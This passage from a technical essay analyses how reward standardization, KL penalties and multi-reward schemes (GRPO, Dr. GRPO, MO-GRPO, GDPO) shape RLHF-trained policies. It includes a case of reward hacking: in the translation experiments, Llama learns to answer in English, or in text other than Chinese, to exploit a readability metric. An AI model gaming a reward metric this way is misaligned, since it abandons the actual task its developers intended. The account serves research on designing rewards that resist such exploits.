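Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*. Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to estimate how far their trained policies fell short of the optimum.

Standardizing replaces r with (r − μ)/s, and the exponential becomes exp(−μ/(sβ)) × exp(r/(sβ)). The first factor is the same for every response, so it cancels when we divide by Z. The second is the original expression with sβ in place of β. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and dividing by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s.

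Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives response A 10% of the time and response B 90% of the time. A's raw score is 0.2 higher than B's.

| Treatment of the reward | Score gap | Equivalent β on the raw reward | Factor on the odds of A | Best policy's probability of A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| Divided by s = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |
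| Divided by s = 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |

The last two rows could come from the same reward model if s were measured on similar prompts for one row and on varied prompts for the other. The responses, their scores and β are the same in both rows, but the best policy is more likely to produce A in one row and B in the other.

The case for standardizing is that one β then has the same effect on reward models whose scores differ only in scale.

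However, the scale of a reward model has a meaning, unlike its zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained its reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. If people prefer A to B by three to one and β is 1, the best policy triples the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B. At a β of 0.05, it multiplies them by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a KL penalty as approximate Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and β controlling the size of the update. On this reading, a reward model that predicts stronger preferences supplies stronger evidence and should move the policy further. Dividing by s removes this effect, so a reward model that barely distinguishes good responses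 from bad ones moves the policy about as far as one that separates them sharply.

How much this loses depends on whether confident reward models are also accurate. Spread is at best a rough guide to accuracy, judging by *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization work with models of three sizes. The reward models' scores on validation data had standard deviations of 1.66 at 1 billion parameters, 1.36 at 2.8 billion and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. The largest model had the widest spread and was the most accurate, predicting 69% of human choices. But the smallest model's scores varied more than the middle model's, even though it was less accurate, at 63% compared with 67%.

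The equivalence between s and β concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures that have the same best policy if each round converges. One periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with the current policy, and the other keeps the original reference and divides β by 2, then 3, and so on. In the experiments, lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed but worse than resetting the reference.

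Rescaling the reward is similar to rescaling β. Apart from a constant, the standardized objective is 1/s times the objective with the raw reward and a KL coefficient of sβ, so the two differ only in the size of the updates. PPO implementations commonly standardize the advantages afterwards, which removes most of that difference. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, does this and describes it as important. When advantages are already standardized, whitening the reward adds less stability, and its main remaining effect is to change the relative weight of the KL penalty.

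### Safety and helpfulness on one scale

Four hypothetical responses to one prompt show how Meta's selection rule works. The scores in the last three columns are logits before whitening.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Meta's rule, tagged prompt | Meta's rule, untagged prompt | Sum of both logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
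| C | 0.14 | 0.95 | −1.82 | −1.82 | 1.13 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.00 |

Helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt, so A and D tie although A is much more helpful. On an untagged prompt, the safety score doesn't affect the reward once it is above the threshold. B therefore comes first despite a safety score of 0.20, and raising that score to 0.90 would not increase its reward.

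A weighted sum uses both scores for every response. It ranks A first because A is both fairly helpful and safe, but it lets C's helpfulness make up for its poor safety, so C beats both B and D. Meta's rule prevents such compensation. If B's safety score fell from 0.20 to 0.14, its reward on an untagged prompt would drop from 1.39 to −1.82, and being more helpful could not raise it.

On untagged prompts, the rule can give a response below the safety threshold a higher reward than a safe but unhelpful one. C scores higher than D because the rule compares C's safety logit directly with D's helpfulness logit. Lowering D's safety score to 0.14 would raise its reward from −2.20 to −1.82. This happens only when the helpfulness score is lower than the safety score that replaces it, so its importance depends on how often helpfulness scores fall below 0.15.

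This comparison also depends on the arbitrary zero points of the two reward models. Adding a constant to every raw helpfulness score could reverse the order of C and D. Meta gave the safety scale some absolute meaning by choosing the 0.15 threshold based on its precision and recall on safety data, but the rule does not require or include a similar calibration of the helpfulness scale.

Llama 2 whitens safety and helpfulness scores with the same mean and standard deviation, so every ranking in the table stays the same, and one safety logit still counts as much as one helpfulness logit. Standardizing each reward separately would have made their relative weight depend on their standard deviations.

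Shared whitening links the two rewards through the KL penalty. Suppose half the selected scores come from each reward model, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by 2. The combined variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so s is 1.41. This makes the penalty 41% heavier relative to both rewards than it would be if each were whitened separately. The gap between the means contains no information about which response to a prompt is better, but it still keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Adding safety prompts to the training mix would also change s.

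On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the responses it flags are unsafe, but it misses 45% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, those missed responses receive their full helpfulness score. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary prompts. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety preference data were unsafe, and if the test set is similar, the threshold wrongly flags about 5% of safe responses. If only 2% of responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one in six flagged responses would be unsafe.

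### What earlier pipelines normalized

Ziegler and colleagues standardized their reward model on responses from the starting model, as the first section described. Their code, documented in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), stores this standardization as a gain and a bias and applies them to every later score.

In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, 6 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. After each step, they raised β if the divergence was above target and lowered it if it was below, changing it by at most 2%. This mostly removes the effect of reward scale on the final policy, because doubling every score would eventually lead to a doubled β. Standardization matters more in their summarization runs, where β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles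 and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean score of 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, adding a bias that gave the labelers' demonstrations a mean score of 0. Neither account describes dividing by a standard deviation. Both pipelines thus normalized the reward's mean, which has no effect on the best policy, but left its scale, which does affect it. The main InstructGPT models also had a term in the objective for predicting ordinary pretraining text, with its own coefficient γ, and the reward's scale affected the relative strength of that term too.

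The zero point does matter when developers assign a fixed score by hand. Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to continuations without a full stop in the right place, which is one standard deviation below the starting model's average. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to summaries that did not end properly, on a scale where only the zero point was fixed. In one published example, their largest reward model scores a finished summary from the supervised model at −3.4, so an unfinished summary, at −1, would have scored higher. Their trained models still learned to end their summaries.

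Dividing s by β puts these penalties on a common scale, the number of nats of divergence whose penalty cancels a reward gain of one standard deviation.

| Pipeline | β | Standard deviation of the reward as used | Nats per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news articles | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | 0.03 | 1 | 33 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 0.05 | 1.66 | 33 |
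| Huang and colleagues, 2.8 billion | 0.05 | 1.36 | 27 |
| Huang and colleagues, 6.9 billion | 0.05 | 1.91 | 38 |
| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion | 0.005 | 1 | 200 |

The comparison is rough because the standard deviations come from different kinds of samples. Divergence also adds up over the words of a response, so chat models that give long answers can accumulate more than models that write one-sentence summaries. But the table does show that, because Huang and colleagues used a single β, one standard deviation of reward offset about 40% more divergence for their largest model than for their middle one.

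Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the smallest model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.3 points of raw reward, and the policies still improved on the training objective. Their summaries ran words together, and a GPT model used as a judge preferred them to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. Standardizing the scores with the same β would have raised the penalties to the equivalent of 4.1 and 7.0 points of raw reward. That might have limited the drift, but a larger β could have done the same.

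### Whitening after the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues' code whitens a second time, after adding the KL penalty. The code applies the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word) and adds the reward model's score at the last one. For each small batch, it divides all these token-level rewards by their standard deviation and keeps their mean. The score and the penalty are divided by the same number, so their balance does not change. In Llama 2, whitening did change the balance because Meta whitened the score before subtracting the penalty.

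Keeping the mean has a side effect. If the token-level rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, a reward v becomes

v/s + m(1 − 1/s).

The second term adds the same constant to every token's reward, so its total grows with response length. In a batch of 30-token summaries that each score 3 at the end and have no KL penalty, m is 0.1 and s is 0.54, which makes the constant −0.086. A summary ten tokens longer loses the equivalent of about 0.46 points of the original score. If the summaries scored −3 instead, the constant would be positive and would favour longer summaries.

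Huang and colleagues tested this form of whitening and found that it made the summaries shorter. The constant may be part of the reason, if the code doesn't also add it to the padding after a summary ends. The constant could not affect the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, where every response had the same length. The practice also spread beyond OpenAI's code. The note *ppo norm* (2023), on PPO implementations, quotes a version in TRL that also keeps the mean.

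*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes this step from normalization with fixed constants estimated before PPO. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a further option, which is to use the statistics of the current batch. If Meta did this, the KL penalty would have loosened whenever the spread of scores shrank. A looser penalty usually leads to a higher reward and a larger departure from the starting policy, as experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) show.

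### What guides and libraries documented in 2025 and 2026

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source implementations standardize the score before PPO. The paper scores each segment of a response separately and found that a single mean and standard deviation did not suffice, because opening segments are often greetings with low rewards. It therefore fits both statistics as a function of position in the response.

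Lambert lists reward normalization, reward whitening and advantage whitening among the choices that vary between implementations, and recommends them for stability. He notes that most modern implementations keep β fixed. With a fixed β, no controller corrects for a change in reward scale, so turning on whitening multiplies the effective penalty by s. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as the reward model's score minus β times the divergence, with no term for the score's scale.

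According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group of responses by default. Users can switch to the standard deviation of the whole batch or turn the division off, and the documentation warns that the size of the updates then depends on the raw reward scale and the composition of the batch. Like Lambert's advice, this warning does not mention the KL penalty, whose strength relative to the reward also changes if β is above zero. For a 0-or-1 reward on a prompt with a 90% pass rate, turning off the division makes the penalty about 3.3 times as strong relative to the reward.

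NVIDIA's NeMo RL library lets developers rescale rewards linearly from a source range to a target range, both of which they choose, and clamps values outside the source range, according to the documentation for *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*. Mapping 0–1 to 0–10 would multiply every difference between rewards by ten and, with β unchanged, make the KL penalty a tenth as strong relative to the reward. If the algorithm then divides by each group's standard deviation, the factor of ten cancels, and only the clamping can still affect the policy.

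## Machine translation trained on accuracy and readability

Ichihara and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, whereas Meta used only one of its two scores for each response. One trained model stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, it produced a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A second copy of the model, trained on separately standardized rewards, wrote a Japanese sentence that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

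The English sentence has the higher raw sum, 1.56 to 1.09, because it scores 0.59 points higher on readability and only 0.12 points lower on accuracy. A weighted sum would also favour it unless accuracy were weighted at least 4.9 times as heavily as readability.

### Why English counts as readable Japanese

The readability score, jReadability, comes from a linear formula. PyPI's *jreadability*, a Python package that Ichihara and colleagues link to, computes it as

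The readability score is 11.724 − 0.056 × words per sentence − 0.126 × % words of Chinese origin − 0.042 × % native Japanese words − 0.145 × % verbs − 0.044 × % auxiliary verbs.

The package's description calls the last group particles. Higher scores mean easier text, and the six reading levels run from 0.5 to 6.5. An English sentence contains no Japanese words, whether native or of Chinese origin. If the software also finds no Japanese verbs or auxiliaries in it, a 14-word English sentence scores about 10.9, far above the easiest level. Ichihara and colleagues report the score on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

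Hasebe and Lee (2015), in *Introducing a Readability Evaluation System for Japanese Language Education*, fitted the formula to passages from 83 textbooks for learners of Japanese and to transcripts of the Japanese parliament. On such text, it explains about 90% of the variation in reading level. They warned that scores easily go out of range when a text has too many words of Chinese origin. The formula has no basis for scoring English.

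The accuracy score, BLEURT, comes from a neural network that compares a translation with a reference translation. The penalty for answering in English should have been large enough to rule that out, but it was only 0.12 points.

### GRPO's advantage for a sum of rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems, with groups of 64 responses per problem. In symbols, response g gets the advantage

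A_g = (R_g − mean(R))/std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this suits reward models, which developers usually train on comparisons between responses to the same question. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, so the division does not rescale it.

*DeepSeekMath* used one reward per response. With K rewards, the obvious extension is to let R be the sum R₁ + … + R_K and standardize it. Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the correlation between each reward and the resulting advantage. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward i, σ the standard deviation of the sum, and Xᵢ the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards.

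1. The covariance of Rᵢ with the total is σᵢ² + Xᵢ, because the total contains Rᵢ itself and all the other rewards.
2. The advantage is the total minus a constant, divided by σ. Its covariance with Rᵢ is therefore (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ.
3. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by σᵢ gives the correlation (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σσᵢ).

For independent rewards, Xᵢ is zero and each reward's correlation with the total is σᵢ/σ. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy update depends almost entirely on the second reward. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the identity also holds in a finite group when the variances and covariances are computed from that group.

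The problem is worse when the two rewards conflict. If their correlation ρ is below −σ₁/σ₂, here −0.2, the low-variance reward is negatively correlated with the advantage, and updates tend to lower it even though it is part of the objective.

| Correlation between the rewards | Low-variance reward and GRPO advantage | High-variance reward and GRPO advantage | Either reward and sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
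| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

This could explain why accuracy fell in the translation experiment. In the original Llama model's translations, the standard deviation of readability was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on text type. If the spread within a group is similar, GRPO would push accuracy down once ρ fell below about −0.3 to −0.4. Ichihara and colleagues tracked the correlation in a run with separately standardized rewards and found it negative.

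### What Dr. GRPO changes

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO that removes two divisions, one by the length of the response and one by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by length penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, which encourages longer wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the difficulty bias described in the first section, and removing this division changes the relative weight of prompts. For a 0-or-1 reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. The update for a prompt with a 50% pass rate is therefore about 5 times as large as for one with a 99% pass rate under GRPO, and about 25 times as large under Dr.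 GRPO.

Removing the division does not change the balance between rewards within a group. Ichihara and colleagues prove in another theorem that all the correlations in Theorem 1 stay the same.

### Standardizing before adding

Ichihara and colleagues' own method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A_g = Σᵢ (Rᵢ,g − mean(Rᵢ))/std(Rᵢ).

Each term has a variance of 1, so the variance of the sum is K + Y, where Y adds up the correlations between all pairs of different rewards, counting each pair twice. The covariance of reward i's z-score with the sum is 1 + Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the sum of its correlations with the other rewards. Theorem 2 follows: the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

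(1 + Zᵢ)/√(K + Y).

When K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the sum of the standardized rewards, whatever their original variances. For example, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 both have a correlation of 0.71 with the sum. Any two rewards have equal correlations with the sum, because both values depend only on the correlation between the two rewards. These values are positive unless the rewards are perfectly negatively correlated.

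Positive rescaling doesn't change a reward's standardized value. Replacing R with aR + b, where a > 0, changes the mean to a × mean + b and the standard deviation to a × std, so b cancels in the numerator and a cancels in the ratio. Under GRPO, by contrast, reporting BLEURT out of 100 instead of 1 would have made the Japanese sentence score higher than the English one.

*Two is better than one* (2026) compares standardizing each reward separately with adding the rewards before standardizing. Both runs used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same prompts, random seeds and other settings. With separate standardization, accuracy on grade-school mathematics reached 73.0% and stayed near its peak. When the rewards were added first, accuracy peaked early and then drifted down. *GDPO* (2026) adds a batch-wise step to the same formula.

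### The translation experiments

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on English–Japanese data from the 2021 to 2023 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and tested them on the 2024 edition. They sampled 8 translations per prompt and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, judged each trained model's translations against those of the untrained model for both accuracy and readability. Their version of Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation but keeps the division by length.

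| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
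| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. MO-GRPO did not lower accuracy in any of them, and it had the highest win rate for each model. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, MO-GRPO scored 0.69 on BLEURT, almost matching the 0.70 that GRPO reached when trained on BLEURT alone.

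The win rates should be read with some caution because no humans evaluated the translations. MO-GRPO barely changed either of Qwen's reward scores, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. Dr. GRPO left both scores unchanged to two decimals and still won 69.6% of the time. The judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO give the two rewards the same relative influence within a group, so that influence doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. The gap probably arises because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, which makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. The raw total has a standard deviation of about 0.2 here, so the penalty is roughly five times as strong, which would keep the Dr. GRPO models closer to where they started. Smaller advantages alone might not have this effect, since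 *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the AdamW optimizer makes training largely insensitive to reward scaling. MO-GRPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's unless the rewards conflict strongly, so a stronger penalty probably doesn't explain its results.

Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with TRank, a readability measure whose scores vary at least about ten times as much as BLEURT's. Llama exploited this measure too. To fix this, the researchers assigned the worst possible readability score to any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese.

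| Training | Non-Chinese outputs, original reward | Win rate | Non-Chinese outputs, patched reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Patching the reward helped GRPO about as much as switching to MO-GRPO did. The patch fixes the underlying fault, that the readability measure gives high scores to text in the wrong language. Standardization only reduces how much a policy gains from that fault, and in the Japanese experiment it may have reduced the gain barely enough. The GRPO-trained Llama scores 0.21 higher on readability than the MO-GRPO one and 0.06 lower on BLEURT, so its combined score is higher if a BLEURT point is worth less than 3.5 readability points. Equal weights on z-scores, computed with the original model's standard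 deviations, make a BLEURT point worth between 2.4 and 3.4. Given the rounding, the two policies are close to a tie on the standardized objective, although the judge clearly preferred the MO-GRPO model, which writes in Japanese.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated on the 2021 data, instead of each group's own statistics. This also avoided the problem, with slightly worse results, and they conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than per-group normalization. They still prefer group statistics because scores vary between types of text. In Llama's Japanese translations, for example, average readability was 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media.

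When the group size on Sarashina was raised from 2 to 6, GRPO's readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed. In a group of two, the responses' z-scores on each reward are equal in size and opposite in sign. If accuracy and readability favor different responses, the z-scores cancel and the pair has no effect. With groups of two, MO-GRPO therefore learned only from pairs in which the same response scored higher on both rewards, and this was enough to improve both accuracy and readability.

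The problem was milder in larger models. GRPO improved the readability of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without reducing its BLEURT score. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised readability from 0.89 to 0.92 but lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57.

### Noise in the bandit, real differences elsewhere

In the bandit experiment from the first section, with 50 actions and three rewards of very different noise levels, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The extra variance there is pure noise, and standardization handles it well. If the policy chooses uniformly among the actions, the correlation with the true value is about 0.30 for the raw sum of the rewards and about 0.91 for the sum of their z-scores. Giving the rewards equal influence still isn't the best choice, since the least noisy reward alone has a correlation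 of 0.995.

The result reverses when the larger spread reflects real differences in usefulness. Suppose two scores measure a translation's accuracy and readability without error, in the same units of usefulness to the reader, and have standard deviations of 5 and 1. The raw sum is then the right objective, and the sum of z-scores correlates with it at only 0.83. A translation 5 units more accurate than average and 1.5 units less readable is 3.5 units more useful. Its z-scores are 1 and −1.5, so MO-GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.5 and trains the model to produce it less often.

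*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about differences between prompts. Three responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get the same z-scores as three with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the first set differs ten times as much in quality. Weng, Hu and colleagues put each reward on a scale from 0 to 1, combine the rewards with a weight they choose, and don't divide by the standard deviation. Their model improved faster without that division. Standardizing each reward separately hides the size of the differences in every reward. If all the translations of an easy sentence are about equally accurate, trivial differences in BLEURT count as much as large differences in readability.

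A developer cannot tell from a standard deviation which of these situations applies. The bandit's designers knew the extra variance was noise because they had added it. For BLEURT and jReadability, a developer would have to check the scores against human judgments.

### Equal influence is a choice of values

Ichihara and colleagues say that MO-GRPO eliminates the need to tune the scales of the rewards by hand. But the method weights one standard deviation of accuracy the same as one standard deviation of readability, and nothing about translation justifies that weighting. A hospital translating dosage instructions should give up much more readability for accuracy than a publisher of children's stories.

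The paper lists equal weighting among its limitations, since it can be problematic when the objectives have different priorities, such as safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. The paper suggests multiplying each z-score by a weight wᵢ and leaves the choice of weights to future work.

That choice mattered a lot in their instruction-following experiment. One reward was a reward model's score, which tends to be higher for long answers. The other was highest when an answer's length was within 10% of a reference answer's.

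| Model | Training | Reward model score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | None | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO successful here because they argue that when two important rewards conflict, the best policy stays close to the original model. This assumes the original model already had the right balance. A developer who cared mainly about the reward model's score would prefer Dr. GRPO, and MO-GRPO's scores were barely better than the original Llama's. No independent judge compared the answers.

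Equal influence also depends on how the developer divides up the objective. If a translation system had one accuracy score and two readability scores that always agreed, then under Theorem 2, accuracy would have a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage and each readability score would have 0.89, because measuring readability twice doubles its weight. Weaker correlations between rewards have a similar effect when there are three or more rewards, but Ichihara and colleagues did not test that many on a language task.

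People who build rankings have the same difficulty. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) studied six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that a component's stated importance often differed greatly from its actual influence. Because of correlations between components, often no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) notes that standardizing the components and weighting them equally does not solve this, because components that correlate more with the others still contribute more.

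Adding rewards also reduces the influence of each existing one. With five uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the advantage, even if one measures correctness and the other four measure presentation. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports failed training runs in which normalizing each reward separately diluted the correctness signal. The evidence comes from one practitioner's logs of small-scale experiments, but the formula predicts the same dilution.

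## Tool calling and length-limited mathematics with separately standardized rewards

Researchers at NVIDIA arrived at almost the same method as MO-GRPO by a different argument. In *GDPO*, which appeared in January 2026 and then at ICML, they object that adding rewards before standardizing them can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums across the batch. They tested it on tool calling, mathematics and coding, where most rewards are 0-or-1 checks, so pass rates determine the rewards' relative weights.

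### What the batch step does

Each reward's z-scores sum to zero within each group, so the mean advantage across the batch is also zero. Batch normalization therefore only divides every advantage by the same number. This leaves the exchange rates between rewards within each prompt and the relative weights of different prompts unchanged.

The step does control the size of the update. The spread of the summed z-scores usually grows with the number of rewards, so dividing by it lets a developer add a reward without making the updates larger. Like the batch-wise step in the first section, this step also enlarges the remaining advantages when many groups have no variation.

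The NVIDIA researchers found that tool-calling runs without this step occasionally failed to converge, though they don't report how often. Since the step only rescales the updates, a lower learning rate might also have prevented those failures.

### Are more distinct advantages better?

The paper's main example has two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response has a total reward of 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the advantages of the lower-scoring and higher-scoring responses before GDPO's batch step.

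| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

(The code on the project page, NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, divides by one less than the number of responses when it computes the variance, which is why a pair scores ±0.71 rather than ±1. All z-scores below use the same convention.)

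The researchers argue that 2 against 0 should produce a stronger signal than 1 against 0, because the better response satisfies two rewards rather than one. That seems reasonable, though it changes only how much one prompt counts relative to another, since GRPO already ranks the responses correctly in both cases. Dropping the division also makes the signal stronger for 2 against 0. GDPO's values are all 1.41 times those in the middle column, so for pairs of responses with equally weighted 0-or-1 rewards, the two methods differ only in the overall size of the update.

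In larger groups, GDPO gives more weight to prompts on which the rewards agree. The sum of two z-scores has a standard deviation of 2 if the rewards agree perfectly, 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are exact opposites. Under GRPO, the advantages for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 unless every response has the same total reward.

*GDPO* also counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, for groups of up to 16 responses and for up to eight rewards. GDPO produces far more than GRPO, while dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds only a few. But this count is weak evidence of a better signal, because it can rise without any new information about which response is better. Weighting one of two binary rewards at 0.99 instead of 1 raises the number of possible totals from three to four (0, 0.99, 1 and 1.99), and adding a random number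 to each reward would make nearly every advantage distinct.

In one example from the January version, GDPO does not preserve a distinction that the paper claims it preserves. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so they cancel and GDPO also gives zero. The same happens whenever two equally weighted 0-or-1 rewards add to 1 for every response, because the second reward is then 1 minus the first.

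With three rewards, equal totals can get unequal advantages:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.13 |

On each of the first two rewards, one response in four succeeds, and standardization puts success 2 points above failure. On the third, two in four succeed, and the gap is 1.73. GDPO therefore trains the policy to produce A and B more often and C and D less often, even though each response passes exactly one check. This weighting depends on the pass rates, not on how much the checks matter. Here it favours the rarer successes, but the gap is as wide at a 75% pass rate as at 25%, so GDPO would also favour passing a check that 75% of responses pass over one that half pass.

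### Should equal totals count equally?

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, applies GDPO to image captioning, using continuous scores between 0 and 1 rather than pass-or-fail checks. It proves that GRPO can lose distinctions even when rewards are continuous.

1. Hold the other responses in the group fixed. The mean and standard deviation of the totals then depend on the remaining response only through its own total.
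2. Its GRPO advantage is therefore a function of its total, and any two combinations of rewards with the same total get the same advantage.
3. With separate standardization, the advantage is a sum of terms that each depend on one reward, and each term has its own mean and standard deviation. Two combinations with the same total will generally get different advantages.

The proof is correct, but a weighted sum is meant to treat equal totals equally. A developer who adds precision and fluency with equal weights has decided that 0.1 more of one makes up for 0.1 less of the other, and can change the weights if that trade-off is wrong. If the rewards are standardized separately, two captions with equal totals can get different scores, and which one scores higher can depend on the other responses in the group.

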